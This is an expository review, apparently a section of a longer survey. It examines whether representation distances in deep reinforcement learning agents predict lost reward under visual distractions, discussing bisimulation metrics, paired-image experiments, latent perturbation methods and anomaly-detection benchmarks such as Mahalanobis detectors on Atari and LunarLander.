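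For example, suppose the cart starts at position 0, and its reward at position x is 1 − |x|, or 0 if that is negative. At each step the agent moves the cart by minus its estimated position, so in training the cart stays at 0 and the return is about 100. A new background now adds 0.5 to every position estimate. The agent moves the cart to −0.5, where the estimate is 0, and the cart stays there with a reward of 0.5 per step. The return falls by about 49.5.

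The reward in this example depends only on the cart's position, so L_r2 = 0 and the representation term is 0. The other terms are also 0 because the starting states and physics haven't changed. If the theorem described an agent acting in the test environment, it would wrongly rule out any loss of reward, even though all its assumptions hold. It is correct only for the quantity in the proof, which is the reward for distracted actions along an undistracted sequence of states. Rewards for being in the right place or moving at the right speed are common in control tasks, so this case is not unusual.

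The missing drift can be put back. Lyu and colleagues include it in a lemma on what happens when a policy's parameters change, and the same steps work for a distraction. They add

drift term = λ · L_t2 · L_π1 · ϱ · (the sum over t = 0, …, T of γ^t · (ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1))

If we add L_r1 = 1, L_φ = 1, L_t1 = 0.5 and L_t2 = 0.1 to the worked example with ϱ = 0.1, then ν = 0.7, differences between states shrink towards zero, and the limit on the loss rises from 20 to about 39. For the cart, however, ν = 2 and the corrected limit has nearly 300 digits. The cart's actual loss is modest because the agent keeps correcting its position, which a product of worst-case constants can't reflect.

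Small representation distances still guarantee small losses of reward once drift is included, as long as all the functions involved are smooth. How small the distances must be depends on the environment's dynamics. Where errors compound, a useful guarantee over 1,000 steps may require a distance too small to measure.

### When the smoothness assumptions fail

Lyu and colleagues name two limitations. Many simulators, including the benchmark they use, don't meet the conditions for reparameterisation, and the physics may not be smooth. They can account for jumps of size at most B by adding constant terms to the bound, but they accept that the theory fails if the size of the jumps is unlimited. Their example of such an abrupt change is a robot dog falling over, which they regard as an emergency rather than a flaw in the theory. But someone who wants a warning of failure would be most interested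 in falls.

They also tested the assumption that the Lipschitz constant L_π1 exists. They sampled pairs of states 10,000 times from a walking task, with and without video backgrounds, and plotted the difference in actions against the difference in representations. The points lay under a straight line, and they took this as confirmation. But any finite set of pairs with distinct representations lies under some line, even if the underlying function has jumps. The assumption is still reasonable for continuous actions, because standard neural networks do have Lipschitz constants. However, the steepest slope in a sample is only a lower bound on the constant, so using it in the formula would not give a guaranteed limit.

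An agent that picks the action with the largest Q-value breaks the assumption outright. If moving right has an estimated value of 0.81 and moving up has 0.80, a tiny shift in the representation can switch the action completely. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the Amidar agent. A weaker guarantee is available for a Q-network with a linear output layer: the agent can't switch from its best action a to another action b as long as

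‖w_a − w_b‖ · ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ < Q̂(s, a) − Q̂(s, b) + (b_a − b_a)

where the last bracket is zero because the constants of the output layer cancel. The same distance can thus be harmless in a state with a clear best action and risky in a state where two actions are nearly tied. A distance score that disregards this margin will treat both states alike.

Lyu and colleagues write that to keep ϱ small, L_φ has to be no larger than ϱ divided by the largest change in the picture. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and imposing it could make the network nearly insensitive to objects that matter as well as to the background. For example, if a new background changes the picture by 50 units, keeping ϱ at 0.1 this way requires L_φ to be at most 0.002. If moving a ball changes the picture by 1 unit, it would then change the representation by at most 0.002.

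A network that gives every picture the same representation has ϱ = 0 and, like a random policy, no generalisation gap from distractions. Lyu and colleagues say, though, that good training performance is a separate requirement. For distance to be meaningful, a representation has to bring together states that differ only in appearance and keep apart states with different consequences.

### Bisimulation: distance by consequences

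Bisimulation makes this requirement precise. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. *DeepMDP* (2019), a paper on learning representations that predict their own future, gives the example of the Atari game Asteroids, where the asteroids' colours vary at random and do not affect play. Two screens that differ only in these colours are therefore bisimilar.

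A yes-or-no relation is too strict for most purposes, since a difference of 0.001 in one reward breaks it. A bisimulation metric measures the degree of difference instead:

d(s₁, s₂) = max over a of [(1 − γ) · |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + γ · W_d(P(s₁, a), P(s₂, a))]

R is the immediate reward and P is the probability distribution over next states. W_d is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If each action has only one possible outcome, W_d is the distance between the two next states. The definition of d is recursive, but it has a unique solution. Starting with all distances at 0 and applying the formula repeatedly converges to it.

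One example is a corridor with one possible move in each state and a discount factor γ of 0.9. State B is one move from a goal worth 1, state A is two moves from it, and state D is a dead end with no reward. The terminal state also gives no further reward, so it is bisimilar to D.

- B and D: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10
- A and D: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09
- A and B: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.19

The best possible returns from two states differ by at most d/(1 − γ). For A and D, that limit is 0.9, exactly the difference between their returns. For A and B, the limit is 1.9, although their returns are 0.9 and 1. The metric places A closer to the dead end D than to B because A and B receive the reward at different times. So even an ideal bisimulation distance doesn't measure lost reward, since a large distance may only mean that the same reward arrives a step later. A small distance does guarantee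 that the best possible returns are similar.

A different metric may serve better when the goal is to choose the right action. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes the policy similarity metric, under which two states are close if their best actions are similar, both now and in the states that follow. In the corridor, the distance between A and B would be zero. The paper proves a limit on how far an agent departs from the best policy if, in each new state, it copies the best action from the closest training state. No such limit holds for a version of the bisimulation metric defined for a particular policy, and representations trained on that version generalised poorly in the paper's experiments.

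### When a network's distances inherit the guarantee

Close representations guarantee similar Q-value estimates, as noted earlier, but not similar true Q-values. *DeepMDP* closes this gap under an extra condition. From each representation and action, a second model must be able to predict the reward and the next representation. Let L_R and L_P be the largest errors in these two predictions, and let K limit how much the model's values change per unit of distance. Then, for the true Q-values of a policy that is smooth in this sense,

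|Q(s₁, a) − Q(s₂, a)| ≤ K · ‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖ + 2 · (L_R + γ · K · L_P)/(1 − γ)

If the predictions are perfect, two states with different values can never share a representation. But even small prediction errors weaken this guarantee considerably. With K = 1, γ = 0.99 and both errors at 0.01, the second term is about 4, so two states whose representations are only 0.1 apart could differ in value by about 4.1.

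These are worst-case errors over all states, and no one can measure them in a large game. A second theorem in *DeepMDP* uses average errors over the states that the policy visits, but multiplies the error part of the bound by 1/p₁ + 1/p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of its steps that the policy spends in the two states. If the policy spends one step in 10,000 in one of them, the multiplier is at least 10,000. The theorem gives no guarantee for a state that the policy never visits, so the theory is weakest for unfamiliar states, where a diagnostic would be most useful.

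*DeepMDP* also proves that the distance between two states' representations, plus an allowance for prediction errors, is an upper bound on their bisimulation distance. As with the bound of Lyu and colleagues, only a small distance is informative, because two bisimilar states may still be far apart in the network. The paper's main results assume that nearby states don't have diverging futures, much as Lyu and colleagues need γν to be below 1 for long episodes.

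### How close trained networks come

Albers, Suau and Oliehoek (2021), in *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, measured how well ordinary deep Q-networks match the bisimulation metric. They used environments small enough to compute every bisimulation distance exactly, and correlated these distances with the Euclidean distances between hidden-layer activations for all pairs of states.

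The main environment was a three-by-three grid in which the agent could move forward or rotate and received a reward of 1 for reaching the centre. The input also contained an irrelevant feature with five possible values, so each real situation had five versions that an ideal representation would merge.

Training had three overlapping phases. The network first separated states by immediate reward, then by rewards two steps ahead, and so on, while the correlation with the bisimulation metric rose. Later, it increasingly grouped states by their Q-values, and in this grid the correlation fell again. This makes sense because the output layer only has to produce Q-values, and states with equal Q-values can have quite different futures.

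The match was never exact. *Learning What to Attend to* (Albers, 2020), the master's thesis behind the paper, reports an inexact match in every environment tested, including a partially observable one in which the network needed memory.

The size of the hidden layer and the format of the input both affected the match. During training, the correlation peaked highest in layers just large enough to learn the best policy, since larger layers could fit the Q-values without merging equivalent states. By the end of training, however, larger layers tended to match better, because small ones lost more of the structure in representing the Q-values. Scaling the irrelevant feature from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1 put the five versions of a situation further apart in the input, and the network merged them less. So two networks that have both learned the task can arrange the same states differently for reasons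 unrelated to how hard those states are.

Albers and colleagues then added a training objective that pushed activations towards the bisimulation distances. In a network with ten hidden units, the final correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.98. To test whether this helped, they drew the irrelevant feature from ranges up to 1,000 times wider than in training. Agents trained with the added objective chose the best action more often over small and moderately wide ranges, but less often over extremely wide ones. Large networks also benefited less at wide ranges, which Albers and colleagues attribute to switching off the objective before training ended.

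In the ideal bisimulation representation of this grid, states with the same best action were 0.141 apart on average, and states with different best actions were 0.144 apart. In a representation arranged by Q-values, the averages were 0.175 and 0.333. The proposed explanation for the failure at extreme ranges is that a feature value the network hasn't fully learned to ignore can more easily push a state into a region with a wrong action in the bisimulation representation. Distance in that representation also carries almost no information about whether two states need different actions.

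Albers and colleagues changed how actions moved the agent, froze the hidden layer and retrained only the output layer. Networks whose representations were closer to the bisimulation metric generally learned more accurate Q-values under the new rules, except when the networks were very small. The best representation for adapting to new rules isn't necessarily the best for detecting a wrong action.

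Another difficulty is that these environments were fully known. The bisimulation distance to a new state depends on the rewards and transitions that follow from it, which are what someone running a diagnostic is trying to find out. A network can only estimate where the state belongs from the observation, so it may match the metric closely on its training states and still place a new state near the wrong ones.

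### Attempts at larger scale

In larger environments, researchers have to estimate the metric from samples. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that sample estimates of the Wasserstein distance are generally biased, so repeated updates converge to the wrong distances. Practical methods also replace the true dynamics with a learned model, and usually compare states only under the agent's current policy instead of under every action. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) extended the guarantees to imperfect policies and approximate dynamics, and identified ways in which the learned representations can degenerate. Its remedies include a limit on the length of the activation vectors and extra rewards that the agent generates for itself. The formula also suggests that if an agent has found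 no reward yet, all the states in its data will look the same and the metric will pull them to one point.

The largest test so far is by Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*. They compared five methods that train representations to match such metrics with two that don't, across 370 combinations of control task and distraction. Besides reward, they measured a denoising factor:

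DF = (N − P)/(N + P)

P is the average distance between representations of the same underlying state with different distractions, and N is the average distance between representations of randomly chosen states. If P is 1 and N is 3, DF is 0.5. A network that ignores distractions completely while keeping different states apart has a DF of 1. The overall scale of the activations doesn't affect DF.

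Luo and colleagues isolated the effect of the metric by training one network only to match it, while a separate agent collected the data. This network filtered out some of the distractions, but less well than a network trained only to predict its own next representation. Adding the metric objective to the prediction objective generally did not help.

Much of the success of the best methods seems to come from parts of their design other than the metric objective. On a hard task in which a simulated finger turns an object, normalising the activations raised DeepMDP's average reward from 168 to 926 without a metric objective. SimSR, the best metric method on that task, scored 885 without this change and 917 with it. SimSR already normalises its representations in another way and also learns to predict them.

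These results are evidence against current ways of learning the metric more than against the metric itself, because an exact metric would ignore irrelevant distractions completely. However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise the conventional definition in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that it measures differences in reward too crudely to separate some distinct situations, and that it fixes the relative weight of immediate rewards and later states in advance. Their revised metric adjusts this weight during training, and they report good results on two sets of simulated control tasks.

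Luo and colleagues calculate the denoising factor only from states that the agent's own policy visits because, they argue, an agent need not filter out distractions in other states. A high score is therefore evidence that distances are reliable in the states the policy visits. The same network's distances could be much less reliable in the off-policy and unreachable states where the Amidar agent did worst.

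## Experiments that change only how a state looks

When Witty and colleagues filled line segments or moved enemies in Amidar, they changed the game as well as the picture, so they had to train benchmark agents to find out how much reward was still available. Changing only the background, colour or texture avoids this problem because the rewards, physics and best actions stay the same. Any drop in return must then come from how the network processes the new picture.

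Another ambiguity in the Amidar result is that the agent's failure may have caused the large distances. The paired representation deviation removes it by comparing two renderings of the same moment, which can't differ because of the agent's failure.

The paired design also has weaknesses. The altered picture must still show everything the agent needs, but a dark background can hide a dark robot arm, for example. The pairs also usually come from a recording of the agent acting on the original pictures. If a new background makes a walking robot fall within a second, the recording contains none of the states in which it lies on the ground.

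### Six training methods compared

Lyu and colleagues used paired images to check whether their bound on lost return fits real agents. They trained agents with six methods on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, a set of simulated control tasks in which the agent sees only images. The methods differ mainly in how they train the encoder, the early layers that produce the representation. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps in the plain environment, where all six methods performed about equally well.

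| Method | Main idea | Usual deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ | Shifts the training images slightly at random | Largest |
| CURL | Trains the encoder to match two views of one image and separate different images | Large |
| PAD | Keeps adapting the encoder in the test environment, without rewards | Large |
| SODA | Trains the encoder to represent altered and unaltered images alike | Small |
| SVEA | Alters the training images strongly and stabilises Q-learning against this | Small |
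| PIE-G | Uses an encoder already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs | Small |

Lyu and colleagues recorded trajectories of 1,000 steps in the plain environment, redrew them with a visual distraction, and averaged the deviation over all the steps. They did this for 100 episodes with varying distractions and five random seeds. One kind of distraction changed the colours at random, and another replaced the background with one of ten videos. The hardest kind used up to 100 faster and more complex videos and removed the reference plane of the ground, which may have made the agent's movement harder to see.

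The deviations mostly agreed with earlier findings on the six methods. In those papers, DrQ often fails under visual changes, CURL and PAD perform moderately, and SVEA and PIE-G are among the strongest. In a task where the agent swings up a pole on a cart, DrQ, CURL and PAD all had larger deviations than SODA, SVEA and PIE-G. A random ordering of the six methods would separate these two groups one time in ten, and would give DrQ, CURL and PAD the larger deviations one time in twenty.

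This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lyu and colleagues rely largely on published returns and don't calculate a correlation. The methods with small deviations are also the ones designed to withstand visual changes, and SODA trains directly for a small deviation. These methods also differ from DrQ in other ways, any of which could explain their better returns.

### Where the order breaks

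The order did not hold in a task where a two-legged walker has to stand, for which Lyu and colleagues compared only DrQ, SVEA and PIE-G. With altered colours and with the hard videos, DrQ had the smallest representation deviation but a larger generalisation gap. With the easy videos, however, DrQ had both a smaller deviation and a higher return than SVEA, 873 against 795 out of a possible 1,000.

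One likely reason is that the distances come from different encoders and so have no common unit. Lyu and colleagues accept that DrQ and PIE-G have different representation spaces, since DrQ's encoder learned from the control task and PIE-G's from photographs. They also propose that DrQ's policy reacts more strongly to a given shift in representation. They had tested their smoothness assumption on pairs of walking states with video backgrounds. Among those pairs, the largest ratio of squared action difference to squared representation difference was 24 for DrQ and 7.8 for PIE-G. Without squaring, the action difference was at most about 4.9 times the representation difference for DrQ and 2.8 times for PIE-G.

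These slopes are inconclusive because they depend on the same arbitrary scale. Doubling DrQ's activations and halving its policy weights would lower its slope to about 2.4, below PIE-G's, without changing its behaviour.

Lyu and colleagues therefore also measured how far the distraction changes the agent's action, which has the same units in every agent. In the standing task, DrQ's actions changed more than those of the other two agents with altered colours and hard videos, consistent with its larger generalisation gap. They conclude that this action deviation may be the better measure of the gap. However, a researcher who has both pictures can compare the actions without looking at the activations, so this conclusion weakens the case for representation distance as a diagnostic. A changed action may also be just as good as the original.

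### Measures without a common scale

The denoising factor of Luo and colleagues avoids the problem of scale by comparing the paired deviation with the distance between different states in the same network. Among their seven methods, SimSR had the highest factor and the highest return in most tasks where the agent receives numerical measurements instead of images. The normalisation that greatly helped DeepMDP increased both the factor and the return for most methods. These results support a link between networks' distances and their robustness, but normalisation could also improve training in ways unrelated to distance.

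Luo and colleagues warn that comparing the factor between agents isn't rigorous, because each agent is scored on the states its own policy visits. In the earlier example, distances of 1 between versions of the same state and 3 between different states gave a factor of 0.5. If that agent gets stuck and sees only similar states, the distance between different states might fall to 1.5. The failure would then lower the factor to 0.2, although the encoder hasn't changed.

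They also found that greyscale videos, the usual distraction in this literature, are not much harder than a plain background for several methods. Even a standard agent lost little reward on test videos it had not seen before. Coloured videos caused larger losses, so they are a better test of whether a measure can predict lost reward.

Another approach is to examine which states are neighbours. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) retrieved the five nearest neighbours of frames from a robotic cube-lifting task, excluding those from the same episode. Neighbours tended to share a background in DreamerV3, an agent that learns partly by reconstructing its input images, and to share the state of the task in the paper's own method. For an encoder like DreamerV3's, a large distance from the reference set may mean only that the background is new.

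All these comparisons rank training methods or encoders, but an alarm has to rank states within one agent. Lyu and colleagues plotted the deviation step by step and found that DrQ's was large at almost every step, so a few odd frames don't explain its high average. They replayed recorded states, though, so they had no return for each pair of frames. A researcher could measure one by starting the agent from each recorded state twice, once with each background, and letting it act for 50 steps. The difference in reward would show how much the agent loses to the distraction in that state, and could be plotted against the deviation.

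### The direction of the shift

The direction of a shift may matter more than its length. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* examined the direction of shifts in a platform game where the agent runs to the right. The table shows how much of the mean shift in the 256 activations fell within the top ten principal components of the training data.

| Visual change | Share of mean shift in the top ten components |
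|---|---|
| New backgrounds | 87.5% |
| Moving shapes that resemble the agent | 96.1% |
| New appearance for the agent | 85.2% |

Training and test activations also varied along nearly the same main directions. The paper concludes that visual changes mostly move activations along existing directions, into regions rarely reached during training.

The earlier objection to the 87.5% applies to all three percentages, because the test activations all came from a single game state. If the training average along the first component is 0, and the chosen state is at 12 with its normal background and at 13 with a new one, the measured shift is 13, but the new background caused only 1 of that.

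The paper repeated the analysis in two control tasks with real video backgrounds. For networks trained on the task, the top ten components accounted for 94–98% of the mean shift. DINOv2, a general-purpose image network whose weights stayed fixed, gave a similar result with mild distractions, but strong distractions increasingly moved its activations in new directions.

If visual changes follow the main training directions, Mahalanobis distance will often miss them, because it gives little weight to deviations in those directions. For the leading components, the paper reports an average discrepancy of about 0.6 training standard deviations between training and test activations. If a Gaussian component shifts by this amount without changing its spread, an alarm that goes off in 5% of training states would go off in only about 9% of test states. A shift this small also fits poorly with the idea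 that test activations land in regions the policy has rarely seen, unless the combination of several components is rare.

### Training the policy to tolerate the shift

The paper's remedy, called Latent Space Perturbation, leaves the pictures alone and adds noise to the representation during training:

1. Collect representations of training observations and compute their leading principal components v₁, …, v_q, with variances λ₁, …, λ_q.
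2. Choose a noise strength pᵢ for each component and draw a random number εᵢ from a standard Gaussian.
3. Give the policy the altered representation φ(s) + p₁√λ₁ε₁v₁ + … + p_q√λ_qε_qv_q.
4. Recompute the components at regular intervals, because the encoder keeps changing.

With a strength of 0.9 and a training standard deviation of 2, the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 1.8. The method used four directions in the platform game and one in the other benchmarks.

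In the platform game, the noise raised the peak average return under new visuals by up to 20%. A strength of about 0.9 worked best, while weaker noise helped less and much stronger noise reduced performance. Some of the gain may come from tuning, since the paper reports the best strength and schedule for each kind of visual change, and the baseline has no such settings.

Adding equal noise in all 256 directions made the agent perform worse than adding none. *Latent Space Perturbations* takes this as proof that the benefit comes from the leading directions. But the equal noise had a standard deviation of 1 even in directions where the training variance was around 10⁻¹³, so it moved activations there about three million training standard deviations from their usual values. The harm may have come from the size of the noise in these minor directions, rather than from perturbing them at all. A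 fairer control would scale the noise to the training variance in every direction, or put the same total amount of noise into randomly chosen directions.

In each of five Procgen games, adding the noise to PPO raised the final reward on held-out levels and reduced the generalisation gap. However, CTRL, which learns representations by comparing trajectories, was clearly better in Heist. New Procgen levels also have new layouts, so these gains aren't purely about appearance. In a simulated task where a robot opens a door, the reward under new visuals was about 20 with the noise and 13 without. In a lifting task, the ordinary agent got worse after an early peak, while the agent trained with noise did substantially better.

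The advantage shrank in tests that inverted all the colours or combined new backgrounds, distracting shapes and a new look for the agent. These changes moved activations in directions along which they had hardly varied during training, and the added noise had not trained the policy to handle movement in those directions.

None of these experiments shows that the size of the shift predicts how much return an agent loses. The percentages for the three visual changes describe where the shift lies, not how large it is, and the paper doesn't relate the shift's total size to the lost return. The colour inversion experiment comes closest, but it links the direction of the shift, rather than its size, to how much the remedy helps.

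Another measurement in the paper suggests that the size of a shift alone would predict poorly across agents. For each Procgen game, the paper reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities before and after moving the representation by 0.9 standard deviations along the leading component. The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change and grows as they differ more. It was 0.062 in Heist and 0.005 in Dodgeball, a twelvefold difference for the same standardised distance. The more sensitive policies tended to need weaker noise, with a correlation of −0.68, but with five games a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in five.

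### Training the encoder to reduce the shift

In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the distance itself. They started from TD-MPC2, an agent that plans by predicting its own future representations. If an unfamiliar background distorts the first representation, the error can grow with each predicted step.

VIGOR trains on pairs of lightly and strongly altered images and adds two penalties. The encoder penalty, a paired representation deviation, is the squared distance between the representations of the two versions after dividing each by its length. The agent also predicts several steps ahead from a mixture of lightly and strongly altered images, and the prediction penalty penalises differences between each prediction and the representation of the lightly altered image that actually comes next.

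Park and colleagues tested the agents on seven kinds of visual distraction without further training. Compared with plain TD-MPC2, the mean return rose from 599 to 778 in six control tasks and from 40 to 132 in four robot manipulation tasks. To separate the two penalties, they removed each in turn and retested the agents on two tasks of each type:

| Version | Control tasks | Robot manipulation |
|---|---|---|
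| Full VIGOR | 100% | 100% |
| Without the encoder penalty | 93% | 88% |
| Without the prediction penalty | 89% | 46% |
| Without either | 76% | 33% |

In the robot tasks, using only the paired-distance penalty raised the return from 33% to 46% of the full method's level, while using only the prediction penalty raised it to 88%. This could mean that similar representations at a single moment aren't enough for an agent that plans several steps ahead. It could also mean that the paired-distance penalty reduced distances for the training alterations but not for the test distractions. Choosing between these explanations would require measuring the distances in all four versions.

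Park and colleagues instead compare latent consistency with performance by eye. They used UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, to map the representations predicted in the walking task by VIGOR, TD-MPC2 and Dr. G, another agent designed for visual changes. VIGOR's predictions for the original and altered backgrounds overlapped, and its return stayed stable. The other two agents had more scattered predictions and lower returns. Three agents on one task can't establish a correlation, and such maps can distort distances.

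They also argue that consistency makes the agent robust, not the choice of image alterations, because VIGOR still worked well with two other kinds of strong alteration. The table is better evidence for this, since agents lost much of their return when the penalties were removed. Camera rotation remained difficult even for the full method.

### What these interventions say about cause

A cleaner test changes the representations of a trained agent. Yoneda, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Through Latent Alignment*, froze the layers that choose the action and adapted only the encoder to the new visuals. They first stored representations collected with random actions in the training environment. In the new environment, a second network learned to distinguish the new representations from the stored ones, while the encoder learned to make them indistinguishable. The method needs no rewards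 and no paired images from the two environments.

The adapted agents performed better under changes of colour, background and camera position. Since the action layers were frozen, the improvement must have come from the new representations. But the smaller distance may not have caused it, because Yoneda and colleagues also trained the encoder to keep the effects of actions predictable.

New representations can match the distribution of the reference set even when individual states have the wrong representations. Suppose a cart spends equal time on the left and right of a track, and an encoder swaps the representations of matching positions on the two sides. The new representations would have the same distribution as the stored ones, so every distance to the reference set would look normal, but the agent would steer the wrong way. The added requirement on actions rules this out, because with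 the swap, a push to the right would appear to move the cart left.

When only a state's appearance changes, a shift in the representations is in a sense always the cause of any lost reward, because identical representations lead to identical behaviour. Undoing that shift completely must therefore restore the return. The success of VIGOR or of latent alignment is good evidence that these methods work, but it can't show that a larger distance means a larger loss.

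Latent Space Perturbation counts against a fixed relationship between distance and lost reward. Its method is meant to make the policy tolerate a shift in the representation, not to make the shift smaller. To the extent that it succeeds, two agents' representations can shift by the same distance under a new background while the agents lose different amounts of reward.

Testing whether size matters requires changing the size while keeping everything else the same. A researcher could run an agent in an environment with a new background and, at each step, also render the original picture. The action layers would then receive

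φ(s) + α[φ(f(s)) − φ(s)]

where α = 0 gives the original representation, α = 1 gives the distracted one, and values in between give part of the shift. The return at each α would show how quickly performance falls as the distance grows. Repeating the test with shifts of the same length in random directions would provide a control. If the two kinds of shift cost different amounts of return, the length of a shift can't by itself predict the loss.

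## Benchmarks that test distance as an alarm for abnormal states

A deployed agent rarely has a second rendering of the same moment, so the alarm has to compare each new state with the reference set alone. To test such an alarm, researchers introduce a known abnormality, such as image noise or a jammed motor. They then score every state and check whether the abnormal ones score higher than the normal ones.

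These benchmarks score detectors on how well they recognise abnormal states, not on how well they predict lost reward. A detector therefore scores lower if it ignores noise that has no effect on the agent's actions, or if it flags a state from ordinary play in which the agent makes a serious mistake.

The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal state scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so random scores give 0.5. If three abnormal states score 3, 5 and 9 and three normal states score 1, 2 and 4, the abnormal state scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, and the AUROC is 0.89.

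AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a real alarm needs one. Benchmarks therefore also report the false-positive rate, the share of normal states that set off the alarm, often at the threshold that catches 95% of abnormal states. Many also report the detection delay, the number of steps from the start of the abnormality to the first alarm.

### Activation distances in six Atari games

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an early version of their detector with one Gaussian per action. The agents had trained with PPO. The detector took the 512 activations of the last hidden layer, reduced them to 50 principal components and used a chi-squared threshold with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. There were three types of abnormal state:

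- Noise: random changes to every pixel.
- Adversarial images: small changes, calculated from the network's own weights, that push the agent towards the action to which it gives the lowest probability.
- Foreign frames: pictures from a different Atari game.

Half the test states were abnormal, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent, when the reference set contained no abnormal states.

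| Agent's game | Abnormal states | Euclidean | Mahalanobis | Robust Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Noise (standard deviation 0.04) | 52.1 | 63.3 | 88.5 |
| Breakout | Adversarial images (size 0.01) | 80.5 | 95.3 | 92.6 |
| Breakout | Frames from Asterix | 56.8 | 50.4 | 90.6 |
| Asterix | Frames from Space Invaders | 48.9 | 49.4 | 46.4 |
| Enduro | Noise (standard deviation 0.2) | 50.0 | 65.9 | 95.9 |
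| Fishing Derby | Frames from Tutankham | 50.2 | 50.4 | 62.0 |
| Tutankham | Frames from Enduro | 50.0 | 99.1 | 94.9 |

The plain Mahalanobis detector did well on adversarial images, with accuracies from 88% to nearly 100% across the six games. It did surprisingly badly on foreign frames. In eight of the twelve pairs of games, its accuracy was within about one percentage point of chance, whereas the robust detector exceeded 80% in ten of the pairs.

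Even the robust detector failed when the Asterix agent received frames from Space Invaders. Its accuracy was 46.4%, which means it flagged ordinary Asterix frames more often than Space Invaders frames, by about seven percentage points. The Asterix network apparently gives Space Invaders frames activations well inside its usual range, even though the two games look quite different to a person.

The robust distance is meant to cope with abnormal states in the reference set, so its large advantage with a clean reference set is unexpected. Part of the advantage probably comes from the threshold. In Enduro, the robust detector had the same accuracy, 95.9%, for five of the six abnormalities. This would happen if it caught every abnormal state and falsely flagged 8.2% of the normal ones. The plain detector reached 99.4% on adversarial images in the same game, so its false-alarm rate there was at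 most 1.2%. So the two detectors' actual false-alarm rates were very different, although the nominal rate was 5% for both.

A looser threshold helped the plain detector in some cases. Raising the nominal rate from 1% to 10% increased the detector's accuracy on Fishing Derby frames from 59% to 77% for the Enduro agent, but its accuracy on Asterix frames stayed at about 50% for the Breakout agent. Zhang and colleagues report accuracies rather than AUROC, which would have measured the quality of the distances separately from the choice of threshold.

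They also put abnormal states into the reference set. When adversarial images made up 10% of it, the plain detector's accuracy on such images in Enduro fell from 99% to 71%, while the robust detector's stayed above 95%. Foreign frames, taken from another game, harmed the robust detector much more. In Breakout, its accuracy on Asterix frames in this comparison was 88% with a clean reference set, 48% when foreign frames made up 1% of the set, and 44% at 10%. One possible reason is that the foreign frames get nearly identical activations and so form a tight cluster. If the Breakout agent responds to them with an action it seldom takes in its own game, they could make up most of that action's group, and the robust fit would then treat them as normal.

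Another experiment used the alarm during training. PPO collected experience from eight copies of a game at once, and halfway through training, four of them began to produce abnormal states. The detector discarded any stretch of play in which it flagged half the states. This reduced the harm that the abnormal states did to the agent's score, but Zhang and colleagues found that reward was "not strongly correlated" with detection ability, and that high accuracy might raise reward only slightly. In some conditions, the Mahalanobis detectors did no better than a Euclidean distance on standardised activations, perhaps because covariance estimates were noisy while the network was still changing.

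The training experiment shows how an alarm can protect the learning process, but not whether it can predict where a finished agent will fail. The tests on finished agents don't measure reward. For frames from another game, lost reward is undefined, because no action in Breakout is right or wrong for a picture of Asterix.

### Comparing scores at the same time step

The Atari tests on finished agents treat each state as a separate picture, but a fault in a working agent can affect every state after it begins. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) therefore built a benchmark from sequences of states. They trained a deep Q-network to land a simulated spacecraft in the game LunarLander and introduced nine kinds of fault, each a third of the way through a 500-step episode. Five of the faults alter a recording of a normal flight, for instance by adding noise to the sensor readings.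 The other four, such as a stuck engine control, act during the flight, so the agent has to deal with the consequences.

Comparing scores after a fault with scores before it in the same episode can give a badly misleading AUROC, because scores often rise during an episode even without a fault. Suppose a detector gives a score of 1 to every state in the first third of a flight and 3 to every later state, whether or not there is a fault. Comparing late states with early ones gives a perfect AUROC of 1, although the detector can't distinguish a faulty flight from a normal one.

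Matched-time evaluation compares each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a normal flight that used the same random seed. In the example, the score at step 300 is 3 in both flights. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.5.

One detector in OOD-RL-Bench estimates Lyapunov divergence, the rate at which initially similar trajectories move apart. Its average AUROC was 0.90 with the ordinary comparison and 0.54 with matched times. On flights without any fault, it still separated late states from early ones with an AUROC of 0.81. Mahalanobis distance had the same problem to a lesser degree, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.68 on these flights.

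Matching by time would also remove the possible timing bias in the Amidar distances, but the failure could still have caused the distance. If a stuck control sends the lander off course, its later positions are unusual because the flight has already gone wrong. Mittag and colleagues deliberately count such consequences as part of the fault.

### Faults that leave each state looking normal

Mahalanobis distance ranked sixth of the eight detectors in OOD-RL-Bench, with a mean AUROC of 0.649. It did much better when sensor readings suddenly shifted to a new range, with an AUROC of 0.981. Because it scores each state separately, it can miss faults that leave individual states looking normal.

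Suppose the lander's sensors report everything ten steps late. Each reading still comes from a normal flight, so its distance from the reference set is as small as usual. Only the relation between readings and actions is wrong. When the agent fires the main engine, the reported speed doesn't show the effect for ten steps.

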